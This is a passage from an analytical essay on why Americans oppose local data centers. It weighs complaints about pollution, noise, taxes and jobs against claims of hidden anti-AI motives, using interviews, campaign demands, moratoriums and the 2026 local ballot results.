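The county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines that July. Tests done for the city had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. It is therefore uncertain how much the turbines harmed anyone's health. The case is still serious because xAI ran dozens of turbines near people's homes before regulators had decided how much it could emit.

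Memphis was unusual in 2025, but other developers are also short of grid power. Clark and colleagues warn that on-site gas turbines tend to make the local air worse.

Data centers also add to carbon emissions, wherever their electricity comes from. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that most complaints about data centers are overblown but accepts this one. It points out that the emissions are small compared with those of agriculture or industry, and that any useful new product that needs electricity has the same drawback. The harm falls on the whole world, especially hot and poor countries, so it is an odd reason to object to a data center in one county rather than another.

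Noise is the hardest complaint to check because a national figure would mean little. Cooling fans run day and night, and their hum can be maddening to people nearby. An organizer told Fortune (2025) about children sleeping in basements with headphones on. A 2024 study by Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded that the noise is rarely loud enough to damage hearing but that some neighbors suffer because it never stops.

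In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from its source doubles. A 60-decibel hum at 200 feet, about as loud as conversation, would fall to roughly 36 decibels at 3,200 feet, quieter than most libraries. Low-pitched sound can carry further, but while noise is a good reason for a few hundred nearby households to object, it is a poor reason for someone five miles away.

### Taxes and jobs

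Loudoun County, Virginia, is the strongest example of the tax revenue data centers can bring. The Washington Examiner, quoting the New York Times, reports that the county expects about $1.3 billion in the next year from a tax on the computer equipment inside them. That is 40% of its tax revenue and about $3,000 for each resident. Servers are expensive and companies replace them every few years, so the county has new equipment to tax long after construction ends.

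Virginia exempts large data centers from sales tax on the same equipment. The exemption cost state and local governments $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the audit commission. A family in Loudoun probably still gains overall, while a family at the other end of Virginia mostly shares the cost. The two families could disagree about whether data centers pay their way even if both describe their own experience accurately.

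The exemption is a real loss only if the companies would have come without it. In 2019, the audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies receiving it would not have come to Virginia otherwise. State auditors in Georgia, however, concluded that most of the investment under their state's exemption would have come anyway. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the tax break, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. Both findings may be right, since Atlanta could attract data centers for other reasons. They may also differ just because it is hard to know what a company would have done without the tax break.

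Other states have given up revenue too. Michigan exempts data center operators from sales and use taxes, according to Fortune (2026). AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, which is highly critical of the industry, cites an estimate that Oregon's schools lost $275 million to property tax abatements in 2024, though those abatements aren't only for data centers. Property tax is a town's main benefit from a data center, so a town that waives it may gain very little.

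Slow Boring argues that the anger at these tax deals is somewhat misguided, because officials grant them to bring in more revenue than they give up. But it also says that writing a tax code that deters companies and then adding special exceptions is bad practice, partly because this looks corrupt even when it isn't.

*Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer 2026) quotes the president as saying that "the jobs are enormous". That is true for the year or two of construction. Virginia's audit commission found that a typical large data center needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it is running. The builders often come from elsewhere and move on to the next site, so residents who say the project won't employ their neighbors for long are usually right.

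### From weak complaints to hidden motives

Many people who look at this evidence decide, as Garimella does, that the complaints are too weak to explain so much anger. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the fear about water a moral panic and a symptom of something deeper. When the something is AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Opponents say they object because of things like bills, water, pollution and taxes.
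2. These complaints are false or greatly exaggerated.
3. People don't oppose something this strongly because of false or exaggerated complaints.
4. So something else is behind the opposition.
5. The most likely candidate is AI.

The first premise is mostly true of what opponents tell pollsters. The second is true of the 267% figure and of most claims about the nation's water, but not of capacity prices in PJM, the turbines in Memphis or the small number of permanent jobs. It also relies heavily on studies of electricity prices that end in 2024, so they don't cover the bills people complained about in 2026.

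Writers rarely state the third premise, that people who make a mistaken complaint must really object to something else, and it is the one that is false. Some parents refuse the measles vaccine because they wrongly believe it causes autism, but their mistake gives us no reason to think they secretly object to something else about it.

A weaker third premise might work. False complaints would point to a hidden motive if people with such a motive were more likely to make them than people who simply believed them. Suppose 100 residents care only about their bills, and another 100 dislike AI and want a respectable reason to object. All 200 have seen the 267% figure on the news, and 70 in each group repeat it at a hearing. A resident who repeats it is then equally likely to belong to either group. The complaint would be evidence of a hidden motive only if the residents who care about their bills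 had checked the figure and stopped using it, and few residents have the time or expertise to check it.

The LessWrong post also claims that people who believe the reassurances "don't care because that wasn't their true objection". This matters more than the post's claim about the facts, because how people respond to correction would be better evidence of their real objection. But showing that data centers use little water can't establish how people respond.

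Even if something else is behind the opposition, the argument doesn't show that it is AI. Garimella starts from the weak complaints and concludes that the causes are distrust and the lack of visible benefits. The pseudonymous writer amuse starts from much the same place in *The Anti-Data Center Hysteria* but concludes that interested parties, some of them foreign, are manufacturing the fear.

A complaint can be true without being what moves people, and the one about bills is a good example. If people were reacting to what data centers had done to their own electricity prices, they should blame data centers much more in PJM's territory than in places where prices rose because of wildfires or old equipment. But in Heatmap's May poll, data centers were the top explanation for higher prices in every region except the West, where they came second by one point. The poll's regions are too broad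 to isolate PJM, but the pattern looks more like the effect of national news than of people's own bills.

That poll's results by age support the same conclusion. Among people aged 18 to 34, 67% put a lot of the blame on data centers, compared with 44% of people over 65, who are more likely to have paid electricity bills for years and noticed them change.

A true complaint can also come from someone with another motive. A Memphis resident who can't stand Elon Musk might talk only about the turbines, and everything she says about them could be accurate. Carol, who talked about her well at the hearing, could have a valid complaint she didn't raise. If her county is in PJM, she may be paying $10 a month more because of data centers without knowing it, since her bill doesn't list that cost separately.

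## What residents, campaigners and politicians say and do

National polls reach hardly anyone who lives beside a proposed data center, and they give people little room to explain why they're angry. Reporters have partly made up for this by visiting the towns where the fights are happening. But their stories often quote residents, organized campaigners and politicians together, and these groups don't always want the same thing.

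### What residents told reporters

Jasmine Sun, the journalist whose interviews Garimella drew on, covers the AI industry from San Francisco and spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan in the summer of 2026. She told Silver (2026), in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, that she had expected residents to hate AI because of jobs, or to be suspicious of companies like OpenAI. She found some dislike of AI, but when she asked activists what had angered them, they mostly talked about a mayor or council they felt had sold out the town to a big corporation.

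Sun heard very little about the technology unless she raised it. When she asked about ChatGPT, people typically said that it sometimes wasn't much use but was fine. She had expected the opposite, so she probably didn't steer people away from the subject on purpose. She may still have done so through her question, because people explaining why they are frustrated with a particular data center will naturally talk about the site and the officials who approved it.

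Mike Trentham, who lives across the street from a proposed data center site in rural Tennessee, wondered in an NPR story on Michigan Public (2026) why a company would want to come "into a community where they're not wanted". Jennifer Corpus, who organizes protests in Hanover County, Virginia, told Shivaram (2026) that the issue had united Republicans and Democrats because "you just don't want it". In The New Republic, Devan Jenkins of Mississippi complained that dump trucks serving a power plant for Elon Musk's xAI were using her grandparents' residential street. The city put up signs banning trucks, but she said the drivers ignored them.

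None of these three mentioned AI in the remarks reporters quoted. At a rally in August, West Philadelphia resident Sharmin Hossain said, "We're scared of AI" (WHYY, *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026). She also brought up the climate, water, electricity prices and surveillance, so Gallup could have counted her in several of its categories. Another protester, Maria Serna, talked about families who had to choose between paying bills and buying food. Neither woman lives near a proposed data center.

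A handful of interviews isn't enough to establish that AI matters more to distant opponents than to neighbors. Pew found that living near a data center makes little difference to people's views, which suggests that any such gap is small.

### Secrecy and disbelief

Many of the residents Sun met were angry about nondisclosure agreements. A developer often compares several towns before choosing one, and the agreements stop those towns from telling each other what they have offered. The agreements also hide the buyer's plans from farmers, who would ask for more money if they knew their land was for a data center.

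The secrecy can backfire. When neighbors notice that someone is buying up farmland, rumors about water and the terms of the deal spread on Facebook, and officials who have signed nondisclosure agreements can't correct them. Several people who supported the projects told Sun they regretted the agreements, and Microsoft has stopped using them.

Secrecy gives residents a reason to distrust the project and lets false claims about local harms go unanswered. It therefore connects distrust and misinformation, which commentators usually treat as rival explanations for the opposition. By the time the company publishes its water plan, people may have no reason to believe it.

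Saline Township, Michigan, has fewer than 3,000 residents and an all part-time board. According to Sun, the board voted 4 to 1 against a data center for Stargate, OpenAI's building program, but the developer sued and the township then accepted the project. A resident could have started out worried about farmland and ended up more worried about whether her vote counted.

Residents' disbelief often comes from local experience. In response to the job promises for the Saline project, Michigan Enjoyer, a conservative-leaning commentary site, recalls the 7,400 jobs that officials had promised for a project in Mundy Township. In Wisconsin, a mother who helped defeat a data center in her neighborhood told UpNorthNews (2026) that nobody does business on a "pinky swear". Barn Raiser reports that when a developer withdrew its plan in Howell Township, Michigan, the local opposition group called the withdrawal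 a tactical pause and expected the developer to return.

Sun, in *No data centers in my backyard*, names four causes of the opposition: the physical effects of the buildings, the lack of a real local choice, weak benefits, and low trust in companies and government across the country. She concludes that "AI populism" is "more about populism than about AI". Activists told her they were not against technology, but they didn't think "an email-writing widget" was worth a data center in their town. That remark is partly a judgment about AI's value, though not a fear of AI. The same people might have accepted the building for something they valued more.

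Sun also noticed golf courses beside the proposed sites in Janesville, Wisconsin, and in Saline. She roughly estimates that a golf course uses about as much water as a data center of the same size, yet nobody complained about the golf courses. This suggests that people don't object to water use as such. But residents may not have known how the two compared, and a golf course that has been there for years doesn't need new approval.

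Some local people want the projects. The head of Georgia's Chamber of Commerce says in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that a data center under construction in his home county will produce more property tax value than all the county's residents combined. Sun found building-trades unions delighted with the work. A union leader told her that sites compete for workers by paying an extra $100 a day in cash. Stories about the backlash rarely mention these supporters, although unions may have influenced its politics. Only one Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin backed a moratorium, and Sun heard that the others didn't want to alienate the unions.

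### How far interviews can go

Interviews are good for finding complaints that pollsters didn't think to list, such as nondisclosure agreements, which few pollsters asked about before reporters wrote about them. But reporters go where there is a dispute, interview people who are willing to talk, and print a few sentences from each. Sun met more activists than a random sample would contain, in two Midwestern states during a heated primary season, so we can't use her interviews to estimate what share of the 71% in Gallup's poll feel the same way.

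An interview also cannot show what would have happened under different conditions. A resident can sincerely say that she would oppose the same building if it stored bank records, but she has not faced that proposal. Carol would have told Sun about her well and perhaps about the county board. Sun would have learned about Carol's son only by asking a different question, such as how Carol first heard that data centers were a problem.

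Public school teachers in Madison told Sun that the fights over data centers had made students who were mildly negative about AI much more hostile to it. If this is common, some of the correlation Public First found between disliking AI and opposing data centers exists because data center fights turn people against AI. This is only a hint, because it is a secondhand account of teenagers' opinions.

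### What campaigners demand

A campaign's demands are often more informative than its slogans because they imply what would make it stop. The group in Howell Township, Livingston County Residents for Responsible Development, was fighting one project. If the developer had left for good, the group would have gotten what it wanted, even if the data center opened in the next state.

Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments against large data centers in ten cities and villages. All ten passed in November, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Many of Ohio's measures ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That is the top of the range the IEA gives for traditional data centers, while large AI data centers use more than 100 megawatts.

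The threshold therefore comes close to banning AI data centers without mentioning AI. A campaigner worried about power lines would choose it because bigger sites do more harm, and one worried about AI would choose it because smaller sites don't train big models. The threshold would also stop a bank from building a 40-megawatt data center, which suggests that the people who set it cared about size at least as much as purpose.

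Some national groups use local rules to oppose data centers. AI Now Institute's *Reject Data Centers That Do Not Fit Within Locality's Goals* suggests that local governments that can't ban data centers outright set goals in advance and refuse any application that doesn't meet them. Socialist organizers in Wisconsin see the fights partly as a way to reach people. One told Shepherd Express, "We view it as a precursor to political consciousness."

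Down With Data Centers, which is planning protests for January 2027, is at the extreme end of the opposition. Its organizers urge visitors to their website to "Stop the AI hype!" and describe themselves as activists and tech workers who want to halt the drive for AI led by "Big Tech oligarchs". By mid-November, the group was announcing actions in 19 countries on four continents. No cooling system or tax payment would satisfy the organizers, nor would moving a data center from Ohio to Ireland.

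The campaign also invites people near an existing or proposed data center to get in touch. A joint protest could therefore include both people who want AI stopped and people who want trucks off their street. Reporters will describe it as a movement against AI or as a land dispute, depending on whether they quote the organizer or a neighbor.

### Opposition on the right

Much of the opposition comes from conservatives, and their campaigns cover nearly the same range of concerns. Humans First, a conservative grassroots movement, organized a protest in Hernando County, Florida, where the county commission unanimously approved a yearlong moratorium. The Verge's *The left and right agree on one thing* describes the group as focused on fighting AI data centers, and its name suggests it objects to more than data center noise.

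The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) takes a more familiar conservative line. Its first complaint is that President Trump's executive order of July 2025 rushed the buildout, and the page promotes a story about power bills paying for Silicon Valley's "AI obsession". An advocate in Prince William County, Virginia, told Fortune that the fight there had never been between Republicans and Democrats. She described it as "people who live here versus people who want to industrialize where we live".

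Bryce (2026), in *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech*, compares the revolt to rural resistance to wind and solar farms. Residents in those fights also worried about property values and neighborhood character. If he is right, AI matters less than many commentators think, because people raised similar objections to projects unrelated to AI. Sun accepts the comparison up to a point but says that solar farms have never attracted such widely shared hatred. The popularity of solar farms in the ITIF poll supports her claim.

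### The claim that China is behind it

Some officials and people in the technology industry have suggested that China is stirring up the opposition. The Philadelphia Inquirer column *You hate data centers* (2026) accuses police and politicians of treating ordinary opponents as possible terrorists or Chinese dupes. But there have been a few violent incidents. According to Reader Supported News' *Opposition to Data Centers*, an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data center said someone fired 13 shots into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

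China would have a motive, because it competes with the United States in AI and would gain if American companies built more slowly, but that isn't evidence that it did anything or that what it did worked. The claim of foreign influence could mean that foreign accounts spread some posts about data centers, which Garimella thinks almost certainly happened, or, more strongly, that most of the opposition wouldn't exist without those accounts.

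Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, says in the Ford School's *Green* (2026) that anyone who doubts the anger is "real and organic" should go to a town hall. Crowded meetings rule out the idea that the opponents are mostly bots, but an observer can't tell whether a foreign post misled some of the residents there.

The origins of the complaints are better evidence. The 267% figure and the story about dry taps both came from American news outlets. In Saline and Howell, people were angry about local deals they could follow at their own township meetings. A foreign campaign could have repeated these complaints, but it had little to add. To show that China was a main cause, someone would have to find places or groups that saw much more of its material and turned against data centers faster as a result, and nobody has published such a comparison.

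### What would end each halt

Politicians' speeches about data centers tend to include every popular complaint, but the measures they propose are more specific. When they propose halting data centers, the conditions for lifting the halt show which problem it is meant to solve.

| Measure | What it would stop | What it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, ordered by Governor Greg Abbott | New construction, for now | Protection for electricity customers, then tougher state rules |
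| New York, ordered by Governor Kathy Hochul | Large data centers, for one year | A fixed period of time |
| Maine, vetoed by Governor Janet Mills | Data centers across the state | A dispute over whether to exempt one old mill site |
| Federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | New construction nationwide | Action by Congress on the harms of AI |

Abbott had wanted Texas to be a global center for Google's AI data centers, but he later made it the second state to pause construction. In an interview broadcast by PBS News, he said developers "dug their own graves" by not working with state and local governments. PBS News reports that he also told regulators to make sure data centers weren't raising Texans' bills, and promised to seek an end to a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. These measures would pose little threat to a company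 that paid its own costs and cooperated with the state, however powerful its AI.

Hochul's order is harder to interpret, because a one-year ban on large sites would suit both people who want time to protect the grid and people who want to slow AI down.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, LD 307, and MultiState reports that opponents turned to local ballots after Governor Mills vetoed it. An argument over a single former mill makes much more sense if the issue is what each site would do for its town than if it is AI, because a data center's location doesn't change how safe the models trained there are. A mill town that has lost its main employer may see a data center very differently from a farming village.

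The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, which Lawfare calls the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, is the clear exception because it targets data centers in order to force a decision about AI.

We shouldn't infer too much about officials' motives from the fact that only the federal bill is mainly about AI. Counties have power over land and governors have power over utilities, so their measures would address those subjects whatever their motives, while Congress is best placed to regulate AI nationally. An official who hated AI would also have reason to write about electricity use, because that would give her moratorium a better chance of surviving in court.

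Abbott was also running for reelection, and his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his change of position an "election time political ploy". His order may reflect what he thought would satisfy angry Texans more than what he believes. It is still useful evidence of public opinion, since a governor's campaign has good reason to find out what bothers voters. He seems to have concluded that it was their bills and the tax break.

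Abdul El-Sayed, who has since won a Senate seat in Michigan, made a similar choice from the opposite side. Sun found that he was worried about the extreme risks of advanced AI and had a plan of about 22 points to regulate it. His team gave her half an hour to discuss it and explained that he couldn't bring it up with reporters after rallies "because no one else cares". In public, he linked data centers to the cost of living.

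In Congress, lawmakers' views on data centers don't follow their views on AI very closely. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member from 1 (skeptical) to 5 (enthusiastic) on five subjects. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If lawmakers' views on data centers mainly reflected their views on AI, the parties should have been about as far apart on the other four subjects.

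### The local votes in November

The midterm elections gave many towns their first direct vote on data centers. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures in 10 states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes in total. Other counts differ slightly. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) found 41 measures, and the same side won all but one. Ruddock puts the number of states at 13.

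In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn each one. With no definite project left to fear, some may have voted to keep another developer from using the same land, and others may have wanted to rebuke the council.

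Lundry groups the measures by what they asked.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

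The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required any very large data center seeking a tax break to post a bond first. It passed with 87% of the vote, as we would expect if voters didn't trust developers to keep their word.

Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center when they can picture one, but are less sure about procedural measures. Those measures also affected other kinds of development, though, so they would have had other opponents. In Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the restrictive side lost, the rule covered large industrial projects in general. Voters who dislike red tape might well reject such a rule even if they didn't want a data center.

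These towns aren't typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already upset. But the national exit polls gave nearly the same result. The NBC News and CBS News polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. In the CBS poll, 62% of Republicans were opposed, although CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most of those Republicans still voted for their party. The opposition in Gallup's poll was clearly more than a passing answer to an interviewer.

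The votes don't show why people oppose data centers, because someone worried about her utility bill and someone worried about superintelligence would mark the ballot the same way.

### Was it a data center election?

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause construction. Ruddock reports that Democrats also won control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996.

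Democrats did well almost everywhere, so data centers may not have caused these victories. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats had little to set them apart on the issue. Democrats may also have run those ads mostly in difficult seats.

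Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI enthusiasts by its ratings. That means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also enthusiasts.

Poll results on whether data centers affected votes vary widely with the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a TrueDot.ai survey a few days before the election, 3% named them as the most important issue.

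TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the gap. It asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. The way the question was asked probably also raised the figure in the University of Virginia survey, where four in five opponents agreed that AI had played a part in their judgment.

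When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably prefer voters to worry about their bills, which a company can offer to cover, rather than AI. But the result agrees with Gallup's independent survey in April, which found almost the same share for AI.

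Lundry thinks this election was about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against. The argument that voters opposed data centers as a symbol of AI works the same way, with AI in place of prices. The polls fit Lundry's version better because far more voters cared about prices than about AI, though a voter could easily have had both in mind.

In the same survey, more people said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (about 28%) than by the data centers themselves (23%). Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans had watched the officials who were closing their schools give "billions to data centers". His complaint is about officials' spending priorities, and would be just as strong if the money had gone to a stadium.

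### Does stopping data centers slow AI?

Some campaigners think blocking data centers could stop AI. Taylor's choke-point argument depends on the weaker claim that refusing sites gives the public real power over the industry. Even if neither is true, a resident may still have opposed a data center because they believed it.

Data Center Watch counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in early 2026. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports more setbacks in the first three months of the year than in all of 2025. Reader Supported News cites a count of at least 50 towns in Michigan alone that had passed measures to pause data centers.

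But the 75 blocked or delayed projects are only about 5% of the 1,500 or more that were in development in February, and they were worth $1.7 billion on average, while the largest sites can cost $10 billion. "Blocked or delayed" also covers both a canceled project and one that opens six months late.

A blocked project may be built elsewhere. Suppose companies plan 100 data centers of equal size and towns block 20 of them. If the companies build 15 of those in other places a year later, the total rises from 80 to 95. A headline about 20 blocked projects would be accurate, but the lasting reduction would be only 5%.

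People in the AI industry told Sun that the opposition is annoying but "a minor roadblock". Moratoriums generally apply to new construction, and a data center takes around four years to come online, so a halt in 2026 would have most of its effect around 2030. Many of these people expect AI to change the world before then, using data centers already under way. They also expect some states to keep welcoming construction, and see Canada and Australia as fallbacks. In October 2025, a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory similarly told Michigan Public (2025), "I don't think development will grind to a halt."

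Developers can't easily move their projects, though, because they want cheap land near the grid and water, often within an hour of a big city, and the number of such sites is limited. When towns were hostile, the industry used to say it would just build in Texas, and Sun says Abbott's pause "spooked people a little bit" for that reason. Building abroad also takes time and raises worries about giving a foreign government control over computers that American companies depend on. Blocking data centers would be a more effective way to stop AI if many places did it at once, which is presumably why the campaigners who want to stop AI are organizing in 19 countries.

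If computing power ran short, AI companies would decide who got it. Sun expects them to protect their research and to limit what ordinary customers use or charge more for it. They might also keep their best models to themselves. The opposition would then reduce the public's access to AI more than it slowed AI development. It would also remove some of the visible benefits that Garimella thinks might have made people more willing to accept data centers.

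Most local measures protect one town but don't stop the same company from building in the next. This makes them a poor way to fight AI, but that matters only to people who want less AI. If the developer leaves for Canada, Carol's well is as safe as if nobody had built the data center.

Schneier and Sanders worry that attention to data centers distracts people from the companies' wealth and political influence. A company that loses a rezoning vote in Ohio still has money and lobbyists. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent millions on the midterms. Ruddock says the fund had little to show for the spending. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also found that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Leading the Future's donors can still afford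 to spend on future elections.

Their worry is less convincing because the local fights have not stayed local. The Philadelphia rally where Hossain and Serna spoke was outside Senator John Fetterman's office, many miles from any proposed site they would have to live with. The rally was about data centers, and one of the protesters' demands was that Fetterman stop taking campaign money from big tech.
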